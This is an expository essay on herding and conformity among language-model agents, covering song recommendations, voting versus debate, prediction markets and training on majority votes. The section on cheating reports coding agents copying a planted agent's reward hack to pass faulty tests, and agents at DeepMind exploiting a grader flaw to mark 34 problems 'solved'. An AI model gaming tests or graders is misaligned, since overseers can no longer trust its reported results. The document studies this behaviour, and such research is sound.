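Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (October 2026) repeated the Music Lab with language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They generated 48 new songs with the AI music program Suno and gave the models only titles and lyrics. Each agent received an age, a gender, a country and two favorite genres. It chose four titles, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song to others.

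Each of 13 models supplied all the agents for one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each, for a total of 168,480 agents. For each model, eight influence worlds listed the titles in random order with the number of earlier recommendations beside each one. The other eight also showed these numbers but ranked the titles by them.

To measure how far a world's recommendations had moved from independent judgment, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If pᵢ is song i's share of recommendations in the influence world and qᵢ its share in the independent world, the divergence is

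$$\sum_{i=1}^{48}p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical. With natural logarithms, it would be about 1.6 if all 48 songs were equally popular in the independent world but recommendations in the influence world went equally to only ten.

The models' average divergence was about nine times the human level when agents saw counts in random order, and four times when the songs were ranked by count. With ranked songs, the divergence averaged 1.19 across all the models. All 13 models also produced worlds that differed more from one another than the human worlds did when songs were unranked, and ten did so when songs were ranked.

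In many worlds, the first few agents determined the result. Hashemi and colleagues correlated the songs' final shares with their shares in the independent world, and the choices of the first 30 agents with those of everyone after them. These are some of the results with ranked songs:

| Population | Correlation of final shares with appeal | Correlation of later choices with the first 30 agents' choices |
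|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.149 | 0.986 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.118 | 0.998 |

Early and late agents may like the same songs, so a high figure in the last column doesn't prove herding. Shared taste could explain much of GPT-5's result, since its final shares stayed close to its independent ones, but it can't explain Gemma's. After the first 30 agents had chosen, the other 690 added almost nothing to the ranking, much as later participants add nothing once an information cascade has begun.

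Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, herded less. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models with unranked songs and 3.2 times as far with ranked ones. Divergence also fell as scores on a general capability index rose, with a rank correlation of −0.85 for ranked songs and −0.55 for unranked ones. Because the reasoning models also scored much higher on this index, 13 models are too few to show whether reasoning or general capability matters more. The 13 did not include the most capable models of late 2026, which may herd less.

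Hashemi and colleagues then applied van de Rijt's test. Human worlds had moved back toward appeal in 15 of 16 cases, but the models' worlds moved in both directions, and with ranked songs the average change was close to zero. This doesn't show that the models would never correct themselves. If they gave popularity a weight of 0.9, the formula above implies that 720 agents would be too few for much correction. Models such as GPT-5 also had less to correct.

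### Which songs get a hearing

Popularity affects which songs people or models examine, and it may also affect how they judge those songs. The two effects multiply. If a high count doubles a song's chance of being among the four an agent examines, and raises its chance of being recommended once examined from 40% to 60%, the song gets three times as many recommendations.

In the Music Lab, download counts seem to have influenced which songs people played but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Krumme and colleagues reproduced the experiment's inequality and unpredictability with a model built on that assumption. This evidence is indirect, since a good fit doesn't rule out other explanations, but it helps explain why the human worlds corrected themselves. If people still judge a song for themselves once they hear it, a popular but mediocre song gets fewer downloads per play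 than a better one.

Hashemi and colleagues conclude that the popularity counts influenced the models both when they chose titles and when they judged lyrics. Agents saw the counts at both steps, and DeepSeek-R1, one model whose reasoning the researchers could read, mentioned popularity every time. Showing the counts at only one step would reveal how much each contributes. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced the average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75, so choosing only a few songs to read accounts for some of the herding but probably not all of it.

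When the order was random and there were no counts, people still favored songs near the top of the list, while most models chose almost evenly from the whole list. Ranking by popularity therefore gave leading songs an extra advantage among people that had nothing to do with the counts. The comparison with ranked songs may understate how much more the models herded than people did.

The comparison is also less certain because the models read lyrics, while Music Lab visitors heard songs. Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matched experiment with people could rule out such differences in design. The difference in task may matter even more, because the visitors chose songs for themselves and the models chose songs to recommend to others. A count of earlier recommendations is reasonable evidence of what others will like, so following it may have been a sensible way to do the task.

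Using copies of one model also makes correction harder, because correction depends on some members resisting the crowd, and copies tend to respond to the same count in the same way. The personas added some variety, but nobody has yet run the experiment with a mixture of models. The songs had no right answer, and the agents had no reward for accuracy. The results therefore show that models can lose their independent judgments, but not that they would accept a false answer because it was popular. Testing that would require questions with known answers.

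### When the behavior that spreads is cheating

Members can also copy one another's conduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied coding agents. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it broke this rule to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected. Exploiting flaws in how work is graded is called reward hacking.

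Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents who cheated rose to 30% within three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

Part of that gap could arise without copying, since neighbors work on the same problem and agents may cheat more on some problems than on others. Vaid's smaller experiments avoid this difficulty by controlling what each agent saw. Adding one accepted cheat to the record of teammates' work raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in the networks, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

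The agents seem to have followed their teammates both for information and for approval. A teammate's code showed them how to pass a test that every honest attempt had failed, and the word "accepted" suggested that the system allowed the cheat. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

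Warnings were less effective when the record showed that a cheat had been accepted. After a teammate warned them against cheating, 82% of agents still cheated if the record marked the earlier cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it didn't show whether the cheat had passed. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate to 12%, compared with 30% without them. The cheating didn't always last, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

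A similar case occurred at Google DeepMind, though nobody had planted a cheater. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents were working on 71 open mathematical problems and had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The method for exploiting it spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. Constantin (2026) writes in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that only 14% of the agents cheated and about a quarter reported the cheating. A minority was enough because each problem needed only one accepted solution, and the agents who objected could not withdraw a solution once the grader had accepted it.

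## Voting and debate among language models

There was no right answer about the songs in the repeated Music Lab, so herding there could not make the agents wrong. When a question does have a right answer, a developer can combine several answers from language models by either counting them as they stand or letting the models read one another's answers first.

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, in which a developer samples one model several times independently, has it reason step by step each time, and keeps the most common final answer. In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues proposed multi-agent debate, in which several models, often copies of the same one, answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise their own over one or more rounds. Both methods improved on a single answer, but because a debate usually ends in a vote, the vote alone could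 explain debate's improvement.

### Five copies on seven tests

To separate the effects of voting and debate, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, gave questions from seven tests to five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. The copies' most common answer was right 76.9% of the time on average before any debate, 73.8% after two rounds of debate and 70.5% after five. A single copy was right 72.1% of the time.

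| Test | One copy | Vote without debate | Vote after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% |
| School mathematics | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% |
| Medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| Completing a description | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Common sense | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| Predicting which reply people prefer | 47.7% | 48.7% | 49.7% |

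Debate scored higher than voting on four tests and tied on one, but its largest lead was less than three percentage points. Voting had the higher average only because debate did much worse on arithmetic. Without that test, debate would have averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. With copies of Llama 3.1 8B, voting won on five of the seven tests and averaged 72.4%, compared with 69.3% after two rounds of debate.

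In arithmetic, copies that made mistakes usually gave different wrong answers, so the vote was almost always right. In medicine, the copies tended to miss the same questions, so the vote was right only 79% of the time. Five independent copies with the same individual accuracy would have produced a correct majority about 93% of the time. Debate therefore did the most harm where the copies' errors were most independent.

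In another version, one agent collected the others' answers and wrote the updated response. This version averaged 65.5% after two rounds, worse than a single copy. It resembles Becker's human networks with a hub, where the group's accuracy depended on one member.

### Why expected belief does not change

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. In each round, the agent reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time it appears.

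They prove that if an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads, its expected belief stays the same after the round. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. On average, the share of new answers that are right equals the share of the agent's existing weight that is on the right answer, so adding the new answers doesn't change the expected share.

Suppose that five agents each have a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. If X of their five answers are right, every agent's new probability of answering correctly is

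$$\frac{3+X}{10}$$

On average, three answers are right, so each agent's expected probability of being right is still 0.60. But the agents' probabilities now rise and fall together, to 0.70 if four of the answers were right and to 0.40 if only one was. A majority vote is right 68.3% of the time before the exchange and 66.7% afterward.

The error correlation has risen from 0 to 0.05. Further rounds would raise it, but never above about 0.12, because each new set of answers is a smaller share of the accumulated weight. In this example, if the weights are reversed so that the agents start out favoring the wrong answer, debate slightly raises the majority's accuracy, from 31.7% to 33.3%.

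Choi and colleagues report that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly constant across rounds, as the theorem predicts. Arithmetic seems to be an exception. The average agent was initially right on 81% of the arithmetic questions, but after three rounds the vote was right on only 67%. At most two of the five agents can have been right on a question that the vote missed, so by then the average agent was right at most 80% of the time, and probably much less often.

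### When a right answer counts for more

The theorem assumes that an agent gives a peer's answer the same weight whether it is right or wrong. That need not be true if the peer also gives reasons, since a good argument may be more convincing than a bad one. Small differences in weight matter a great deal in the example:

| Weight added by a right answer and by a wrong one | Average agent | Majority vote |
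|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | 60.0% | 68.3% |
| 1 and 1 | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| 1.5 and 1 | 64.7% | 73.8% |
| 1 and 1.5 | 55.2% | 58.5% |

A right answer needs to count only about 10% more than a wrong one for the vote to be as accurate after the exchange as before it.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a theory by Hu and colleagues (2025) of when debate helps. In this theory, agents treat each response as evidence about the concept behind the question, and estimate how likely that response would be under each possible concept. If at least one response fits the true concept better than any other concept, reading it raises expected accuracy, and under some further conditions the debate beats the initial vote.

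Yoa and colleagues point out that the two theories are compatible. Choi and colleagues describe agents that can't tell a right response from a wrong one, while Hu and colleagues assume that agents can, at least partly. That ability is Goldman's condition for a follower's agreement to count as evidence. Which theory applies depends on how real models respond to right and wrong peers.

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for herding. Each model answered a question, saw the answers of six invented peers, who gave no reasons, and answered again. The models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers when all six peers agreed on a wrong one, and corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers when all six gave the right one.

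Unanimously wrong peers raised the first figure by 47.3 percentage points compared with a mixed group, while unanimously right peers raised the second by only 18.8. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the right answer already had the most votes in the mixed group, where three peers gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder.

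The models changed a quarter of their answers even when all six peers expressed uncertainty, so some of the changes had little to do with following the group. The four models also differed greatly. Qwen abandoned 95.5% of its right answers and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones, so it followed the group almost regardless of whether the group was right. Gemma abandoned 18.4% of its right answers and corrected 5.0% of its wrong ones.

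### Resisting wrong groups and accepting right ones

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, ran a larger test with 23 models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each answered alone, then learned that four peers unanimously gave a different answer:

| Questions | Right answers kept against a wrong group | Wrong answers corrected by a right group |
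|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| Obscure facts | 17.8% | 94.3% |

On all three sets, a group that was right changed a larger share of answers than a group that was wrong, the opposite of what Qu and colleagues found. This is probably because models are less sure of their wrong answers. Similarly, in estimation experiments, accurate people are more resistant to changing their answers. Right answers therefore gain some extra weight even if no agent recognizes a good argument. But models accept almost any answer they cannot check, as they did with the obscure facts.

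A one-line reason made wrong peers slightly more persuasive. On broad-knowledge questions, a unanimous wrong group overturned 22.8% of right answers when it gave no reasons and 24.9% when it did. Expressing certainty lowered the figure to 18.6%.

Hussain and Nielbo found that instructions meant to make a model more independent also make it reject correct advice. On broad-knowledge questions, telling models to reflect before answering helped them keep 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers but correct 15.3 points fewer of their wrong ones. The instruction is therefore worth using only if a model that is right meets a wrong group about twice as often as a model that is wrong meets a right group. Their instruction to change an answer only for a reason the model could name also led models to reject correct advice.

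Hussain and Nielbo found that one intervention, asking models to work through the question before committing to an answer, improved both the share of right answers kept and the share of wrong answers corrected. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer, the first rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and the second from 62.9% to 72.5%. In subjects that depend on recalling facts, neither changed much. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects only after seeing a similar pattern across datasets, although an independent rater who did not know the results classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

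A model that works out the answer itself has evidence that didn't come from the group, so it can give right answers more weight. But being able to work out the answer is not enough, since debate hurt Qwen2.5-7B most in arithmetic, where answers are easy to derive. Perhaps the agents relied on the numbers already in the debate instead of recalculating.

### Whether a right minority survives

If four agents are right and persuade the fifth, the average agent becomes more accurate but the vote doesn't change. Debate improves on a vote only if a correct minority persuades the majority, or the group finds an answer that none of its members started with.

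Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, studied both possibilities with a logic puzzle in which players decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. They compared groups of three agents, each running a small language model, with 500 human group chats. When exactly one agent began with the right answer, the group's final average score was below that agent's initial score in about half the runs. The same happened in 53% to 79% of the human groups, depending on whether the other members had agreed with each other. Even when all three agents began with the right answer, at least one had abandoned it by the end in 35% of those runs.

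The models followed majorities more often than people did and reached consensus sooner. They were also more likely to never mention a card that only one of them had initially chosen, so some private information was never shared.

Discussion could still produce an answer better than any of the initial ones, which a vote that selects among them cannot do. Groups of three Qwen3-14B copies raised their average score from 0.73 to 0.85, which was on average 0.11 above the best initial answer in the group. Some of this gain may have come from having more time to think rather than from the other agents, since the copies all had the same training.

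Mixing different models improved the average member's result because it produced more varied initial answers, but it also made the group more likely to lose its best answer. More variety meant a larger improvement when no model began with the right answer, but once a model had it, variety gave the group more ways to move away from it.

### Confidence and criticism

Agents may give right answers more weight if each agent reports how sure it is. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10, to make that rating match their accuracy, and to use other agents' ratings when revising their answers. If confident answers are more often right, weighting by confidence makes the expected belief in the right answer rise instead of staying constant. Zhu and colleagues report that their methods beat ordinary debate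 and majority voting on six tests.

They also changed how a debate begins, by sampling extra answers and starting from a varied selection of them. They prove that this helps if debates that begin with more distinct answers succeed more often. That condition is doubtful when agents mainly count votes, so the method needs agents that can recognize the right answer when they read it. If 14 of 20 samples agree on the right answer, starting with five different answers discards that agreement and leaves the right answer with one vote in five.

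Recognizing right answers is what Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, try to teach. During training, the model sees two of its own attempts at a problem, often with conflicting answers, and earns a reward for reaching the correct one. Liu and colleagues extend the theorem by letting each agent add weight from its own criticism of what it has read. Its expected belief in the right answer then changes by

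$$\frac{\delta}{W+C}$$

where W is the agent's total weight before the round and C is the weight it adds during the round. The advantage of criticism, δ, is the weight that criticism gives the right answer beyond what the agent's existing belief would have given it.

In the five-agent example, suppose each agent's criticism adds a weight of 1, of which 0.8 goes to the right answer. Then δ is 0.2, W is 5 and C is 6, so expected belief rises from 0.600 to 0.618. The next round adds only 0.011, because the agent has accumulated more weight and its belief is closer to what the criticism supports. Reading the same material also makes the agents' errors more correlated. Liu and colleagues argue that this is why debates often improve for a round or two and then get worse.

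Because debate helps only under some conditions, Yoa and colleagues propose a system in which a single agent answers first and consults a peer only if its answer looks uncertain. They report that the system is about as accurate as multi-agent methods and uses little more computation than a single agent.

### Different evidence

Agents can also gain from debate if each knows something the others don't. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes the opposite situation, in which three copies of GPT-5.5 with different roles judged whether a claim followed from the same fixed set of documents. The paper reports that debate neither consistently helped nor consistently failed, and notes that discussion can't reveal a source that no agent received.

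*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that were deliberately given different evidence. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini forecast 375 events from Polymarket. Every agent read the most relevant half of the available articles, and the system divided the rest among them. The agents first made forecasts without seeing one another's, then read the others' probabilities and reasons and revised their own. The system then averaged the forecasts, giving more extreme ones more weight.

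| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No exchange | 0.206 |
| One exchange, with some private articles | 0.178 |
| Two exchanges | 0.196 |
| One exchange, all articles shared | 0.193 |
| One exchange of probabilities without reasons | 0.211 |

Agents who exchanged only probabilities did no better than agents who didn't communicate at all. A probability gives only an agent's conclusion, without the reasons that could pass on part of what was in its private article.

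The benefit of dividing up the articles is less certain. When Li and colleagues ran the main version three times, its average score was 0.189 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so its advantage over sharing all the articles could easily be due to chance. Its advantage over exchanging only probabilities is more convincing. The exchange reduced the variance among the agents' forecasts by 73% in the main version and by at least 90% when the agents shared everything. The reduction was also at least 90% when the system divided the articles at random instead of by relevance, so private articles alone were not enough to preserve disagreement.

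### Larger and newer models

Larger models may be better debaters. *L-MAD* (2026) found that in legal reasoning, discussion until consensus generally beat voting among models with at least 30 billion parameters, but voting beat discussion among models with 8 billion.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often models adopted a wrong answer from seven peers. Models with at least 27 billion parameters did so 7.1% of the time when no peer gave the right answer, and less often with each peer that did. Models with at most 4 billion parameters did so 27.8% of the time, and one correct peer didn't help them. Their rate fell to 3.5% only when four of the seven peers were correct, so the small models were roughly following the majority. Hussain and Nielbo, however, found that size made no difference among their models with at least 14 billion parameters. The more accurate models resisted wrong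 groups better, whatever their size.

Some systems built from stronger models use debate only where voting fails. *Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro* (2026) describes the winning entry in a 2026 physics contest, in which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 answered independently. The system accepted any answer that at least two of them shared and sent only the remaining questions to debate. This prevents debate from overturning an independent majority, even when the minority answer is right.

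### Agents who read one another's suspicions

When a system of cooperating agents fails, its developers need to know which part was responsible. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked the agents themselves. Each agent reviewed the record, then voted privately on which components had caused the failure. In a second version, the agents read a summary of everyone's reviews before voting. In a third, they could also question one another.

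The models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, and two older open models from OpenAI. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested each on three benchmarks. Reading the summary made unanimous votes more common in all nine tests. In six of them accuracy hardly changed, but it fell sharply in the other three, which used a simulated trading firm with twelve agents and one planted fault:

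| Model | One outside evaluator | Private votes | Votes after reading the summary | Votes after questioning too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 66.7% | 53.9% | 50.0% |

One data feed in the trading records reported company results from after the simulated date, a harmless oddity. Most agents noticed it, but when they voted alone they usually named the component with the planted fault. After reading that many others suspected the analyst who used the feed, they added that analyst to their votes. With GPT-OSS 120B, 82% of the votes kept the faulty component and added one without a fault.

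Suppose eight of the twelve agents privately name the culprit and four name nobody. After reading the summary, the eight name both the culprit and the analyst, and the other four name only the analyst. The analyst now has 12 votes and the culprit has 8, although no agent has withdrawn its correct accusation. Unlike in an information cascade, the private signals are still visible in the votes.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest dividing each vote equally among the components it names. In this example, the analyst would still win by 8 to 4. They also suggest asking each agent for a single cause, which would force the eight to choose between their own suspect and the group's. They haven't tested either idea.

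The 49-point losses are probably unusual. The oddity gave every agent the same reason to suspect a component that was not at fault, and the summary drew attention to that component by listing those flagged by more than one agent. The other benchmarks had no such component. On one of them, reading the summary raised the share of GPT-OSS 120B's individual votes that were exactly right from 20% to 36%, but the group's accuracy barely changed because unanimous votes became three times as common. As on Estimize, seeing the others' views helped individual members but not the aggregate.

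Questioning recovered part of the loss for two of the three models on the trading benchmark, but it made all three less accurate on a benchmark about a rehabilitation clinic. Private voting beat the outside evaluator in all nine tests. On the trading benchmark, it used between a sixth and a quarter as much text as the version with questioning.

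## When the ensemble's own answer is the standard of success

In the experiments on voting and debate, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell when agents had agreed on a wrong one. When nobody can check an answer, or checking takes too much time or money, members are sometimes rewarded for matching the aggregate instead of the truth, which encourages them to follow the others.

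### Beauty contests

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper contest. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice of all the readers. To win, a reader has to guess what the others will pick, knowing that they are guessing too. If everyone expects everyone else to pick the six faces in the top row, each reader's best choice is to pick those six, whatever they look like.

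A prediction market can work the same way. Manifold's *Will the % chance of this question be positive or negative* resolves YES if its own price is above 50% at the start of 2026, and NO otherwise. If the price is 60% just before the deadline, a YES contract that costs 60 cents is about to pay $1, so traders buy until the price is close to 100%. If the price is 39%, as it once was on this question, the contract is about to become worthless, so traders sell until the price is close to zero. Either extreme becomes correct because the market reached it, and no fact outside the market favors one over the other.

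Months before the deadline, a price of 39% can be reasonable if traders see a 39% chance that the crowd will settle on YES. But this price only forecasts the traders' own behavior, so Avery and Zemsky's argument against cascades doesn't apply. Under the payment rule that Galanis used for language-model traders, someone with no information but enough money to outlast the other side could raise the price from 39% to 51%, keep it there until the deadline, and earn 100 ln(0.51/0.39), or about £27.

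Karkar and Chopra (2026) dropped a similar question while choosing forecasting questions for language models in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, because it gave no real signal of forecasting skill.

Organizers have also used final prices to settle ordinary questions. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took much longer than planned, so the researchers paid traders according to the final prices, which later proved correct for 75% of the outcomes. The review points out that this result doesn't support settling markets on their own prices, because the traders had expected the replication results to decide their payments. If they had known the rule in advance, they would have had reason to predict each other's bets, as in Keynes's beauty contest, instead of the replication results.

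### Paying forecasters against a later forecast

Events can never settle some important questions, such as what would have happened under a different policy. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market for such questions. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and state one probability each. After each forecast, the market has a small probability α of ending. The last forecast, called the reference, stands in for the truth. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone before them earns money for moving the forecast toward the reference.

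If the previous forecast was q₀, the forecaster says q, and the reference is r, the payment is

$$r\ln\frac{q}{q_0}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}$$

The two logarithms, one for each outcome, come from the payment rule in Galanis's markets. The self-resolving market pays their average, weighted by the reference.

Suppose the previous forecast is 60%, a forecaster says 70%, and the organizer multiplies all payments by $100. If the reference is 80%, the forecaster earns $6.58 (80% of $15.42 minus 20% of $28.77). If the reference is 60%, they lose $2.26. They break even if the reference is about 65%.

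Because the market stops at random, forecasters don't know whether they will be among the last k. If α is 1/50 and k is 10, the market collects 50 forecasts on average, and each forecaster has an 82% chance of being paid by the formula. So even the person who supplies the reference has a reason to take the question seriously.

The gap of k forecasters makes lying unprofitable. Srinivasan and colleagues show what can happen without it, using a market that starts at 50%. The first forecaster's evidence will put the probability at either 49% or 99%. The second forecaster has almost no evidence, and the first is scored against the second's report. If the first forecaster's evidence points to 49%, reporting 49% earns about 2 cents. Reporting 99% instead earns $64, because it persuades the second forecaster to report about 99% too.

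Later evidence weakens the lie's effect on the reference. Suppose five forecasters follow the first, each with an independent signal that is right 70% of the time, and the last of them supplies the reference. Claiming 99% still earns the first forecaster $39 on average, but if ten forecasters follow, it loses $16.

A forecaster who believes the probability is 70%, and whose report the others believe, should expect the reference to be 70% on average, so honest forecasters don't have to predict which way later evidence will point. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if k is large enough, truthful reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that each forecaster does best by being truthful if the others are.

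The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, care only about their expected payment, and start from the same beliefs, and that they all know this about one another. Different signals must lead to different forecasts, so that later forecasters can work out what earlier ones knew. Every signal must carry some minimum amount of information, and none can be extremely rare. The signals must also be independent of one another once the truth is fixed.

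Independence is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Suppose a misleading report has convinced everyone that an event is 80% likely, and one forecaster learns that the true chance is 30%. In an ordinary market, the forecaster would earn $58 on average by moving the forecast from 80% to 30%. In the self-resolving market, if later forecasters trust the report and return to 80%, the forecaster loses $53 for the same correction. The market cannot penalize a mistake its members share, even though it can collect evidence they hold separately.

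### Why silence can still be an equilibrium

Keynes's problem also remains. If everyone expects the others to say 90% regardless of their evidence, each person does best by saying 90% too. Someone who says 70% instead loses about $12, and the next person earns that $12 by moving the forecast back to 90%.

In this outcome, everyone after the first forecaster repeats the previous forecast without moving it, and so earns nothing from the payment formula. (If the market started at 50%, the first forecaster earns $37 for moving it to 90%.) Truthful forecasters expect to earn more than zero, so Srinivasan and colleagues regard the uninformative equilibria as less plausible.

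But the payments for truthful reports can be small. In the earlier example, someone who honestly moved the forecast from 60% to 70% would expect to earn $2.16. If finding the evidence took an hour, they might prefer to repeat the last number and earn nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the question of effort for future work.

In another equilibrium, everyone reports the probability of the opposite outcome, and the payments are the same. If each forecast were scored against the one a fixed, even number of places ahead, forecasters could also alternate between 0% and 100% and each earn an unlimited amount. Scoring everyone against the final forecast prevents this. It also limits the organizer's cost, because the payments for successive moves add up to the payment for a single move from the starting forecast to the final one. In a market that starts at 50%, that total is at most $69, plus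 the flat fees.

Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments and say that tests of related schemes have had mixed results. For now, the case for these markets rests mainly on the theorem.

### Training a model on its own majority vote

Training can reward language models for agreement. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward usually comes from comparing each answer with a known solution. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the known solution with the model's own majority vote.

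For each question, the method samples 64 answers from the model and uses the most common one as the label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The method updates the model using 32 of the answers, then repeats the process with the updated model, so the most common answers in one round influence the answers sampled in the next.

They trained models separately on each of three mathematics tests and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, using the test questions but not the solutions:

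| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

A simple calculation shows where such gains can come from. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds on whichever answer the model gives most often. If the model starts out right 60% of the time on a question, five rounds raise the odds on the right answer from 3:2 to 48:1, and the model is then right 98% of the time. If it starts out right 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the rest of the time, it is right only 2% of the time after five rounds.

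On a test where the majority answer is right for 70% of the questions, overall accuracy rises from 54% to 69%, because the gains on those questions outweigh the losses on the rest. On the other 30%, where the majority is wrong, the model's accuracy falls from 40% to almost zero.

Taking more samples makes this worse. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of wrong labels: the model's most likely answer may be wrong, or the sample's majority may differ from that answer by chance. Larger samples fix only the second. On a yes-or-no question where the model is right 40% of the time, the majority of 15 samples is wrong 79% of the time, and the majority of 65 is wrong 95% of the time.

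Wang and colleagues note that, without outside information, a confident wrong majority generally looks just like a confident right one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that on hard science problems, small models' majority votes are worse than a single answer more often than they are better.

### Doing better than the first vote

In the simple model, accuracy can't exceed the share of questions on which the majority starts out right. Zuo and colleagues' language models exceeded that limit. On AMC, a small Qwen model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy of its majority vote before training.

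The gain comes partly from the fact that training on one question changes the model's answers to others. What the model learns from questions where its votes are right can correct its votes on other questions, and the method takes a new vote each round. Some of the gain may also have little to do with mathematics. The same small model initially solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 36% of those of medium difficulty. Training raised its accuracy on the easiest problems to 71% and cut the average length of its answers by 73%, so it may partly have learned to finish its answers properly.

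Zuo and colleagues also describe a "lucky hit", where a wrong label still produces the correct reward. Suppose the right answer is 12, and ten samples contain 15 three times, 12 once and six other numbers once each. The label is 15, the most common answer, but the six other wrong answers still correctly get a reward of zero. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the first labels were right, but 92% of the rewards matched what the true solution would have given.

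The 92% overstates the quality of the training signal. In the example, all three rewarded answers are wrong and the only right answer earned nothing, so training on this question pushes the model toward 15. The lucky hits disappear as the model's answers become less scattered.

### Collapse

Zuo and colleagues suggested that this kind of training could support unlimited learning on large datasets, but their mathematics tests had at most 500 questions. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) applied the same reward to larger training sets and measured accuracy on separate tests. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on majority votes initially worked about as well as training on the true solutions.

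On DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult contest problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed while the reward for agreement rose sharply. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1.

That answer earns the highest possible reward because every sample agrees with the majority, as when everyone picks the top row of photographs. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, this reward drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer to 100%, whether or not it is right. The collapse on DAPO went further, since the answer 1 had not initially been the most likely one for most of the problems.

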